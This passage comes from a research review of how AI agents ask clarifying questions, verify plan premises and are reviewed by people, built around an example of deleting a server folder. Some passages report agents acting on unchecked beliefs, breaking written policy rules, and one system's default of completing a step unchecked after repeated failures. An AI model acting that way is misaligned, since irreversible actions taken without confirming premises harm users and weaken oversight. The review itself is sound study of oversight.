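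In other settings, recent agents still waste many of their questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On tasks that asked for information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions across all models, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

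Agents were much better at following a direct request to check in. On tasks that required an action, they asked questions in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review things first, compared with 16% where the user told them to go ahead. In the first group, they mostly asked for confirmation. A user can therefore easily get more questions by asking to see the plan first, but the agent may ask for confirmation without mentioning the assumption behind the action.

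### When the answer arrives

The value of an answer also depends on how much the agent has already done. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this in more than 6,000 runs, using four models and 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW. The researchers switched off the agent's ability to ask and supplied the missing information at a fixed point, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." This separates the value of the answer from the agent's skill in noticing that it needs one.

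The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model typically took with the full request. Other runs either had the full request from the start or never received the information. The results below are pass@3 scores, and "input" means which file or data source to use.

| Missing information and benchmark | Full request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
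|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Constraints, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10% of the run was almost as good as knowing it from the start. After 30%, the answer had lost about three-quarters of its value, and by 70% it had none left. In one task, the user wanted data that would open in a spreadsheet. Agents that didn't know this produced JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

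A user who gets only one attempt would see lower success rates than these. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a pass@3 of 0.78 would mean about 40% per attempt, and 0.40 would mean about 16%. In AM-Bench, agents given an ambiguous goal succeeded at least once in three runs 39.7% of the time, but in all three only 10.8% of the time. An average over repeated attempts is also less useful when the first attempt can do irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

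#### The commitment inequality

Gulati and colleagues explain the effect of delay with an inequality:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t), the agent's commitment, is the share of its actions so far that depended on the missing information. On MCP-Atlas, knowing the goal from the start raised pass@3 by 0.40. If half the agent's actions had depended on its guess about the goal, the answer could now add at most 0.20 under the inequality. Almost everything an agent does depends on its goal, so the value of an answer about the goal should fall quickly. A wrong data source affects only the steps that use the data, so the value of an answer about the source should fall more slowly.

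The inequality assumes that the agent can't undo these actions, which is often false. Suppose the agent on the server spends 30 steps measuring folders and comparing dates because it believes archive has a backup. By this definition it is heavily committed, yet it loses only a little time if the user then says there is no backup. Once it takes the next step and deletes the folder, that answer is no longer any use. A better measure of commitment would weight each action by how hard it is to reverse. The experiment also never measured C(t), so it doesn't test the inequality directly.

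#### Whether a late answer is worse than none

On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the constraints after 90% of the run scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for agents that never learned them. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that supplying any kind of information after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never supplying it. The body of the paper acknowledges that late constraint answers helped on this benchmark.

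The full results contain 22 scores for answers that arrived at 70% or 90%. Twelve are higher than the score with no answer, four are the same and six are lower. All eight SWE-Bench Pro scores are higher. The largest drop on MCP-Atlas, from 0.60 to 0.40 for context, is a difference of one in a sample of five. The drop from 0.33 to 0.25 for input comes from a larger sample but amounts to only about two of the 28 combinations of model and task.

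Software repairs may tolerate late answers because an agent can rewrite its changes until it submits them. A few SWE-Bench Pro tasks took a single action when the agent had the full request, so the answer arrived after the first action in all five conditions, including the 90% one. This probably makes answers at 90% look more useful than they are.

A late answer could still do harm if it prompted a hurried repair. In one office task, agents that learned halfway through that a budget should be in thousands tried to rescale their finished figures, and some introduced rounding errors. But the experiment doesn't justify withholding late corrections in general, and on the server the user should mention the missing backup even if the agent is about to type the last command.

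#### When agents ask if left to themselves

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions, 100 for each of three models, in which agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These rates are low, given that the researchers had warned the agents that critical information might be missing and instructed them to ask for it. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%.

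The researchers conclude that no model asked at the best time, but the evidence for this comes from two benchmarks. The sharp decline in the value of goal answers appeared on MCP-Atlas, while the sessions used TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace. The timing of goal answers made no clear difference there, and agents given the full request still passed at most 29% of tasks.

The rates also changed with the set-up. When Pu and colleagues tested the same three models on incomplete tasks from the same simulated workplace, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The task selection and instructions differed, so a single asking rate is weak evidence of how often a model asks in general.

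Agents discover many gaps only while they work, so they can't ask everything at the start. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks but not look at the databases, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent can settle what the user wants before it starts, but it may have to look around the server before it knows there is a folder called archive to ask about. It should ask about the folder as soon as it plans to delete it.

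### Questions and interruptions in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, across about 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more often as tasks got more complex, but interruptions rose more slowly, and on complex tasks the agent asked more often than people interrupted.

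The most common reasons for each were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct the agent or explain technical details that it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
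| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly a third of interruptions were to supply missing context or corrections, and many of these probably fixed a false or missing belief that the user noticed after the work had begun. For example, a user might see the agent editing the wrong configuration file and tell it which one the program reads. Only 5% of interruptions changed what the agent was supposed to do.

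In the largest group of questions, the agent asked the user to choose between approaches. Such questions can reveal an assumption, but they are often about preferences instead. For example, a user can pick the better of two ways to clear a disk without learning that both depend on having a backup.

As people gained experience, they also seem to have moved from approving the agent's actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Those who had used Claude Code for around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between a user message and the agent's next stop), while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. The share of sessions with full automatic approval, in which the agent acts without the user approving each step, rose from roughly 20% among newer users to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

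Watching an agent and stepping in when it makes a mistake is reasonable for most coding work, because the user can undo a bad edit. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. For those few, stepping in after seeing the action is too late. Watching also misses errors that aren't visible on the screen. An agent's false belief about a backup, for example, may not become visible until someone needs the files.

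These figures are more realistic than benchmark results in one respect, because real users had something to gain or lose. But Claude itself classified the sessions, and the data don't show whether the answers improved the work. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks. Interruption counts also omit false assumptions that neither the user nor the agent noticed.

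### Users who always know the answer

In most of these experiments, a program simulated the user. The simulated users in LHAW and HiL-Bench had the exact information the researchers had removed, and they replied whenever a question concerned it. In the timing experiment, the agent received the correct answer without having to ask. Real people may be away from their desks, misunderstand the question, or not know the answer.

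Some users can't answer a clarifying question because they haven't decided what they want. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that some users make vague requests and leave the decisions to the agent, while others change their goals partway through. A simulated user with a fixed task description does neither.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the user in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

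The bias can go in either direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail customer-service tasks. Tests with simulated users overestimated how well agents did on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on challenging ones. Changing the model that played the user moved the agents' success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Neither study was specifically about clarifying questions, so they don't show how far the gains in LHAW would shrink with real users.

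*PersonaCUABench* used a less perfect simulated user, whose answers added details that weren't in the task 78% of the time and contradicted the task 9% of the time. Cases with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. On the same tasks, cases with a question scored higher than cases without one for four models and lower for five. This last result falls far short of a 32-point gain, but it doesn't prove that asking was useless, because agents tend to ask more on tasks that are going badly.

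The earlier calculation for the server also assumed that the user always knows whether a backup exists. With a 5% chance of no backup, the average time lost by asking was 6.5 minutes. If the user replies "I don't know" two times in five, and the agent then copies the folder to be safe, the average rises to 17.9 minutes, which is still better than the 30 minutes for copying every time. But if the user always says "yes, I think so" without checking, the average is 55 minutes. That is worse than deleting the folder without asking, because the agent waits five minutes for an answer and then deletes it anyway.

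## Checking a plan's premises before it runs

A user who says "yes, I think so" about a backup may be wrong, and the plan to delete the archive will still look sensible. Plan verification is a more mechanical check. Before the agent acts, a program can compare the plan with a written description of the world to work out whether each step is possible and whether the goal is met after the last step.

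### Checking the server plan by hand

The written description, or planning model, consists of the starting facts, the goal, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Researchers usually write these models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which automated planners accept as input.

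In a small model of the server, the initial facts are that archive is on the server, that archive has a backup, and that a second disk has room. The goal is free space on the server. There are two actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Delete archive | Archive is on the server; archive has a backup | The server has free space; archive is no longer on the server |
| Copy archive to the second disk | Archive is on the server; the second disk has room | Archive has a backup |

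A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. The one-step plan "delete archive" has two preconditions, and both are among the initial facts, so the agent can take the step. Its effects add free space to the list of facts, which satisfies the goal, so the plan is valid.

Suppose the user says that there is no backup. The agent removes that fact from the list and checks the plan again. The plan now fails at its first step because the deletion needs a backup. VAL, a standard program for validating PDDL plans, reports the failed step and the missing precondition, which the agent can use to fix the plan. "Copy archive, then delete it" passes because copying adds the backup that the deletion needs. But the new plan assumes that the second disk has room, which nobody had a reason to check when the plan was only to delete.

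The agent can also use a checker to help find the assumptions that matter, by flipping each recorded fact in turn and rerunning the check. For the one-step plan, flipping the fact about the second disk changes nothing, but flipping the fact about the backup breaks the plan. This method finds only facts that would make the plan fail if they were false, so it would miss the overlooked cache of temporary files.

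Unrecorded facts are harder to handle. Classical planners treat any fact missing from the list as false. This is cautious when the precondition is that a backup exists, because an agent that never looked for one can't delete the folder. But if the precondition is "no program is using archive", the checker treats the folder as idle when nobody has looked. It is safer to require the agent to establish this, with a precondition such as "the agent has confirmed that archive is idle".

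### What a valid plan proves

The first check approved a plan that would have destroyed the only copy of the files because the description it relied on was false. The checker correctly showed that the plan followed from that description. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) states that planners and verification tools can validate a plan when the specifications are correct.

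The preconditions and goal in the description can be wrong too, as well as the initial facts. The server will delete a folder whether or not a copy exists, so "archive has a backup" is a precondition only because somebody wrote it as a rule. Without that rule, the one-step plan would pass even after the user's correction, because nothing in the model would connect the backup to the deletion. The goal is also incomplete, because it includes freeing space but not keeping the files.

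Language models often make mistakes of this kind when they write the description themselves. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), most of the PDDL that models produced in one earlier benchmark had valid syntax, but only 25% to 34% of it had the right meaning. Current models probably do better. Still, a missing precondition is much easier to overlook than a syntax error, because a syntax error stops the checker, while a missing precondition lets it approve plans it should reject.

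Human correction should therefore focus mainly on the description of facts and rules that the plan is checked against. A program can check the logic of a forty-step plan faster and more reliably than the user can, but it can't detect that the company never copied the archive. The user needs to see the facts and rules that the check relied on in ordinary language, with the source of each.

### Pairing a language model with a checker

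*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design. A language model proposes a plan, and a group of "critics" tests it. Some critics check correctness, as VAL does, and others judge qualities such as style. A controller combines their objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until all the correctness critics accept the plan.

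In their earlier tests, only about 12% of the plans GPT-4 wrote by itself worked. With feedback from VAL, its success rate reached 82% within 15 rounds on Blocks World, a set of block-stacking puzzles, and 70% on a set of delivery problems. The rate reached only about 10% when the researchers disguised the names in the block puzzles, because GPT-4 rarely proposed anything close to a workable plan.

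In this design, experts check the model of the domain once, and users fill in the details of each new problem. Kambhampati and colleagues kept both groups out of the repeated prompting because it would take too much of their time, and because a person who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer. This division suits stable rules such as "a deletion requires a backup", but someone or something still has to check for each new problem whether archive currently has a backup.

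Language models can now plan. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) still consider them unreliable on complex planning tasks, but they also cite a November 2025 paper titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Premises still need checking as planning improves, because even a perfect planner will delete a folder if its list of facts wrongly includes a backup.

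#### Making the plan check its own premises

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies plans that contain branches, so the checker doesn't have to know every fact in advance. In one example, an agent cancels airline reservations under a policy that forbids cancelling a booking if the passenger has already flown part of it. The agent's first plan looks up the reservation, checks that the booking is less than 24 hours old, and cancels it. The verifier rejects this plan before the agent calls any tool, because one path reaches the cancellation without checking whether the passenger has flown.

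The corresponding rule for the server is that every deletion must come after a backup check on the same folder has returned "true". The verifier examines every path through the plan, including the one where the check returns "false". It can approve the plan without establishing whether a backup exists, because the agent has to check for one before each deletion instead of assuming it is there.

Agents often depart from their plans, so Soteria also checks each tool call just before it runs and blocks any call that would break a rule. The agent can then consult the verified plan for another way to do the task. On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria's agents broke no rules, while agents using the other methods complied in at most 93% of cases. Soteria also completed more tasks than the best alternative for every combination of model and benchmark, by between 5 and 44 percentage points.

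These are violations of written rules. A language model drafts the rules from the company's policy, and people then compare them with the policy clause by clause and add what is missing. The system also depends on its tools reporting accurately. If a backup job writes an empty file but the log records it as successful, the check returns "true" and the files are lost even though the agent followed every rule.

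#### Whether agents look before they act

An agent without such rules has to decide for itself when to check a fact. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, such as assigning patients to hospital beds, each based on a formal model in the planning language PDDL that the agents couldn't see. In one version, the language model submitted a complete plan. In the other, an agent acted one step at a time and could ask for the current state at any point, but a single action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt.

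The best result on the 40 solvable tasks fell from 78% for complete plans to 40% for step-by-step agents, even though an agent could have written the whole plan first and then carried it out. The agents checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. Unmet preconditions ended about two-thirds of the attempts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents acted too confidently on beliefs about the state that they rarely checked.

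When a second call to the same model reviewed each action, unmet preconditions remained about as common and more attempts ran out of steps. The reviewer received the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state, so it had no new evidence about whether a precondition held.

The other ten tasks were impossible, and the models and agents recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts. The server task could also be impossible. If there is no backup and the second disk is full, the agent can take neither action in the small model, and it should report this instead of looking for a way around the rule. The study used four old models without built-in reasoning because the methods being tested were designed for such models. Newer models surely plan better, but these results don't show whether they check a plan's premises more often.

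#### When the checker is also a language model

Most everyday tasks have no PDDL model. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser method called constraint-guided execution. Before work begins, a language model turns the request into a list of constraints, each with a single condition. After each step, the model picks out the relevant constraints, and two further model calls check whether the result violates any of them. If it does, the agent retries the step using the reason for the failure.

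On a set of scheduling problems, GPT-4o found the expected answer 58% of the time alone and 81% with RunAgent. Without the constraint checks, RunAgent scored 75%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the system, such as carrying out the plan strictly one step at a time. A language model judges whether each constraint is met, so the checks can't guarantee that it is, but they can cover conditions that nobody has formalised.

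Users can also supply "facts", such as whether a "day" includes the night. RunAgent uses these only when it checks constraints, so a corrected fact can get a bad result rejected without directly guiding the next attempt. RunAgent also has a risky default of letting a language model complete a step with no further checks after a set number of failures. That may be fine for a calendar, but on the server the agent would delete the folder because it had repeatedly failed to confirm the backup, when it should stop instead.

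### Changing the person's model or the agent's

A plan can look wrong to a user because the user has a fact wrong. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as a way to correct such mistakes. In its example, a robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will think the plan includes a pointless step. The robot can explain the step by pointing out one missing precondition, that moving requires a tucked arm.

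In general, the method looks for the smallest set of changes to the person's model that makes the agent's plan optimal in it:

cost of the agent's plan in the changed model = lowest cost of any plan in the changed model

The search starts from the person's model and tries changes that bring it closer to the agent's, testing the smallest sets of changes first. In tests on block puzzles where the two models differed in ten places, two or three changes were enough. The search can be slow. On one problem, it took 18 seconds when the models had three differences and almost two hours when they had ten.

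The shortest explanation can also become insufficient when the person learns more. If the person later finds out that the robot must crouch before moving, but doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the body, the plan seems to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that remains sufficient whatever other differences the person discovers between their understanding and the robot's.

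Suppose the agent on the server plans to copy archive before deleting it, and the user thinks the copy is a waste of time because they believe there is a backup. The smallest explanation the agent can give is "Archive has no backup." This helps the user understand the plan if the agent is right, but replaces the user's true belief with a false one if the agent is wrong. The method has no safeguard against this. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) acknowledges that the robot assumes its own model is correct.

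Reconciliation also can't reveal a mistake that the user and the agent share. If both believe the backup exists, their models match, deletion looks optimal, and the agent has nothing to explain. A list of the plan's premises would at least give the user a reason to question whether the backup exists.

#### Repairing the agent's model

To correct the agent's beliefs, the search has to run in the opposite direction, looking for the smallest change to the agent's model that fits what the person knows, after which the agent plans again. Chakraborti and colleagues mention only in passing that a person might negotiate with the robot to update its model. *RADAR-X* (2020), a planning aid for settings such as naval missions, at least lets the user respond with an alternative plan, then provides both an explanation and revised suggestions.

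If the user states a fact, such as that the archive folder has no backup, the agent can easily correct its list of assumptions by deleting "archive has a backup". An objection such as "no, don't do that" is harder to use, because many small changes to the list would explain it. The backup may be missing, a program may be using the folder, or the user may want to approve deletions personally.

Examples of good and bad plans can narrow down how a planning model should be corrected. Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, correct planning models using plans known to fail. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) has language models propose the repairs and gives a clear test for them. In the repaired model, plans known to work must still reach the goal, and a plan known to fail at a certain step must be executable up to that step but not through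 it.

These methods repair the rules for actions, but the same test works for facts. Suppose the agent assumes a backup exists, and the user rejects "delete archive" but accepts "copy archive, then delete it". Removing the backup from the initial facts fits both answers. Adding a rule that the user must approve every deletion does not fit, because it would also block the second plan. The agent therefore learns much more from one acceptable alternative than from a refusal. Asking whether there is a backup would be even quicker, if the agent thinks of it.

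### A study of explanations in conversation

Repairing a model this way takes some back-and-forth, and most users can't read PDDL. Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether a language model could make this conversation easier. They recruited 131 people online to plan a family's afternoon from 19 activities that couldn't all fit. Each activity was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the combination worth the most.

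A planning program worked out which activities conflicted. For instance, a parent might be unable to both cook dinner and take the children to a match, and dropping either one would resolve the conflict. In one group, 65 people chose questions from a fixed menu and received answers built from templates. The other 66 people could type their own questions or pick from suggestions. GPT-4.1-mini translated this second group's questions for the planning program and put the program's answers into ordinary language.

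| | Fixed menu | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum score | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average number of questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but people in the conversation group rated the explanations as more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. Within that group, those who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), a pattern that didn't appear in the menu group. This may only mean that more motivated people both asked more and tried harder. The researchers reviewed 100 of the model's translations of people's questions and found 91 correct.

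The result supports conversation as a more pleasant way to explore a plan, but it offers little evidence about correcting false beliefs. The study fixed the facts and the actions, so a participant who thought the match started at noon had no way to say so. The pilot study is more relevant to assumptions. Participants had trouble thinking of questions until the researchers added suggestions, and in the main study people took 62% of their questions from those suggestions. Without suggestions, users may therefore not think to ask an agent, "Are you assuming there's a backup?"

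### Who can confirm a premise

The agent should check a premise itself if a tool can easily settle it. On the server, it can check the size of the folder, whether any program has it open, and what the backup log contains. A log entry shows that a backup job ran, a listing of the backup shows that the files are there, and restoring one file and comparing it with the original shows that at least part of the backup works. Before a permanent deletion, the restore test, which is the strongest of the three, is probably worth a few minutes. The agent should record each result with its source and time, and repeat any quick check just before it acts, because a program may have started using the folder since the first check.

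Other premises are known only to a person. For example, a colleague may keep a copy on a drive in her desk, or the user may have promised an auditor to keep the files until spring. The agent should ask about such premises, or state the premise and proceed if a mistake would be easy to fix. It helps to include what the agent has already found and what depends on the answer: "The log shows no backup of archive. Is there a copy anywhere else? If not, I'll copy it before deleting it." The agent should also record how the person knows, because "I restored a file from it last week" is much better evidence than "I think so". If the person doesn't know, the agent should leave the premise marked as unknown.

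Some premises can't be confirmed in advance. If an agent plans to delete files, for example, no one can know whether someone will need one of them next year or whether the backup disk will fail the week after the deletion. If the agent asks the user, it will get a guess, which it might then record as a fact. It should keep the premise marked as unknown and look for a plan that works whether or not the premise holds.

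A checker can test the plan once with the premise true and once with it false. "Delete archive and its backup" is acceptable only if nobody will need the files. "Move archive to the second disk and keep it there for a year" frees the same space and is acceptable in both cases, at least for that year. The number of cases doubles with each unknown premise, so ten unknown premises give 1,024 cases. A program can check that many for a plan this small, but it is too many for a person to check. If no plan works in every case, perhaps because the second disk is full, the agent should tell the user which risk remains and let them decide whether to delete the folder.

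## What people catch when they review reasoning, plans and assumptions

An agent can show the user every premise of its plan and still delete the only copy of the files, because the user may approve the plan without noticing that the premise "archive has a backup" is false. Whether people notice an error like this depends on what the display shows, what they already know, and how much they trust the agent. Researchers studied the problem in military and industrial automation long before language-model agents existed, and there are fewer experiments with language-model agents.

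### Three levels of transparency

Much of the older research uses a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model as a guide to what an agent's display should contain. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of a changing situation. In an earlier theory, Endsley had divided it into perceiving the elements of the situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The SAT model has a corresponding level of information for each part:

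| Level | What the display shows | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | "To free space, I plan to delete archive." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Archive is the largest folder I'm allowed to delete, and it has a backup." |
| 3 | Expected results, chance of success and uncertainty | "This will free 400 GB. There is a small chance that you couldn't restore the files." |

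Chen and colleagues drew partly on the belief-desire-intention model. An agent's goals and intentions clearly belong in level 1, but its beliefs are split between levels 2 and 3. Most working assumptions belong in level 2 because they are reasons for the plan, but "nobody will need these files next year" is a prediction and belongs in level 3. Constraints are in level 2 and uncertainty about the outcome is in level 3, so a display that stops at level 2 could present a guess about the backup as fact.

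One of their examples suggests that it is better for an agent to report missing information as part of its reasoning, at level 2. A robot accompanying soldiers has to cross an area but doesn't know where it would have cover from enemy fire, and it should say so there. An agent on the server could likewise write "I found no record of a backup" next to the step that needs one.

A display does not have to present the levels in order. In an emergency, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Those could be enough to decide whether to stop the agent, but the operator would not see the beliefs that might need correcting.

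Chen and colleagues want displays to produce calibrated trust, or trust that matches the agent's reliability. A display that exposes weak reasoning should therefore make people trust the agent less. Researchers call accepting wrong advice misuse and rejecting correct advice disuse. A reviewer's catch rate covers only wrong advice, so a display can reduce disuse without helping reviewers catch more errors.

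### Choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues measured both kinds of error. Their 193 participants, mostly students, each completed 120 simulated missions. For each mission they chose between two unmanned vehicles, with advice from a program called the Recommender. It compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, and adjusted the figures for hazards such as thunderstorms. Sometimes it left out a relevant hazard or miscalculated its effect, so its wrong recommendations came from faulty premises, which participants could find by comparing its figures with the map.

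Every participant saw the program's final scores for both vehicles. About half also saw which hazards it had counted and how much each changed the score, so an overlooked hazard showed up as a missing symbol. The program was reliable on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the program's information was accurate.

The extra detail helped people accept good advice. They correctly accepted a recommendation and correctly judged its information 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those who saw only the scores. They also made correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds instead of 18. But the detail didn't help them reject bad advice. With the more reliable program, people rejected 65% of wrong recommendations when they saw the detail and 67% when they didn't. People who saw the detail with the less reliable program rejected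 76%.

Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants with a reliable program examined the extra detail less carefully, though they did not track where participants looked. If so, people may catch a smaller share of an agent's false assumptions as the agent improves. These participants were better prepared than most users. They had two 20-minute training sessions and practice missions, knew the program could be wrong, and learned after every mission whether it had been. By contrast, a user who approves an agent's deletion may not find out for months that the backup was missing.

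#### What the reviewer already knows

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues varied how much people knew independently of the agent. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of one crewed vehicle and two robotic ones, while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Within each experiment, different groups saw different amounts of the agent's reasoning. The main sign of complacency, or insufficient checking, was accepting a wrong suggestion.

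Access to the agent's reasoning reduced complacency in the experiment where participants had information about only their current route. In the other experiment, where they also had information about the suggested alternative, access to the reasoning had little effect, and differences between individuals mattered more. In both experiments, adding information that made the situation ambiguous seemed to encourage complacency. More detail can therefore make a review worse if it leaves people unsure what to conclude.

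The results may differ because people who knew about both routes could compare them without the agent's help. Wright and colleagues also point out that earlier research leaves it unclear whether people who go along with a wrong suggestion are not paying attention or realise that they know too little to overrule the agent. A more noticeable warning might help an inattentive user, but a user who doesn't know where the company keeps its backups needs information, such as a link to the list of backed-up files.

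#### Results across experiments

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experimental studies, about half of them military. In six, people responded to an agent's proposals, for example by choosing among plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles. Three of these studies found that transparency helped people both accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, while one found no such effect. None of the six found that it increased mental workload.

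Transparency also tended to help when people supervised an agent and could step in. When people only watched an agent, the benefits were unclear, partly because they had few tasks on which researchers could measure performance. Reviewing assumptions before an action is most like responding to a proposal, so the evidence is encouraging. However, the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and only four of the 17 studies used experts in the relevant field.

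Where the information appears may also matter. In experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson that the review covers, nuclear control-room operators performed better when the displays showed automatic activity next to the equipment concerned and the system explained what it was doing. In a further experiment, an agent ran much more of the plant and separate screens showed its activities. With those screens, operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. The type of automation had also changed, so the screens may not be the only cause. But van de Merwe and colleagues suggest operators may have struggled to watch the plant and the agent at the same time.

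### Editing an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well ordinary users could review and repair plans written by a language model. The study recruited 248 people online for six simulated tasks. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than today's models. It wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into an action.

About half of the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps before the agent started. Independently of this, about half could approve or change each action while the agent worked. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered the whole request with all the necessary details. Three of the six original plans were flawed.

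| Task | Quality of original plan | Average quality when people could edit | People who trusted the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 80–89% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 79–89% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 90–97% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 94–97% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 84–87% |
| Plan a trip | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% |

The ranges cover the groups with and without control over individual actions, and the last column includes only people who couldn't edit the plans. On average, these people trusted the flawed plans as often as the good ones, 87% of the time. Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate on any task, and made it less accurate on the alarm task.

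Editing improved the currency plan, made no clear difference to the credit card plan, and made the other four worse. The original currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. When people could edit the plan, 10% to 13% of attempts produced the correct result. The training had explained the rule about steps, but someone reading the plan for its meaning would have seen both transactions and had little reason to object.

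The success rate on the alarm task was 89% to 95% when people left the plan alone and 75% to 82% when they could edit it. Some participants may have taken the invitation to edit as a sign that something needed fixing. An unnecessary edit to a server agent's plan could remove the step that checks the backup.

On the trip task, by contrast, the plan was good, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could check individual actions got the right result in 22% to 23% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't. The agent made this error after the planning stage, so people couldn't have caught it by reviewing the plan.

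The flaws in these plans were steps that combined two actions or didn't match the action the task needed, rather than false beliefs about the world. Participants also worked on invented requests, so they had no private knowledge to contribute. The study is therefore better evidence that people trust plausible plans when they shouldn't than that they can't correct a false claim about their own server.

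### Listing requirements and assumptions

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that lists an agent's assumptions. They used Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that operate a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan before it runs, take control of the browser, and approve or reject irreversible actions. They can also read a trace, a record of the agent's steps with explanations, summaries and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

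#### Errors during live tasks

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

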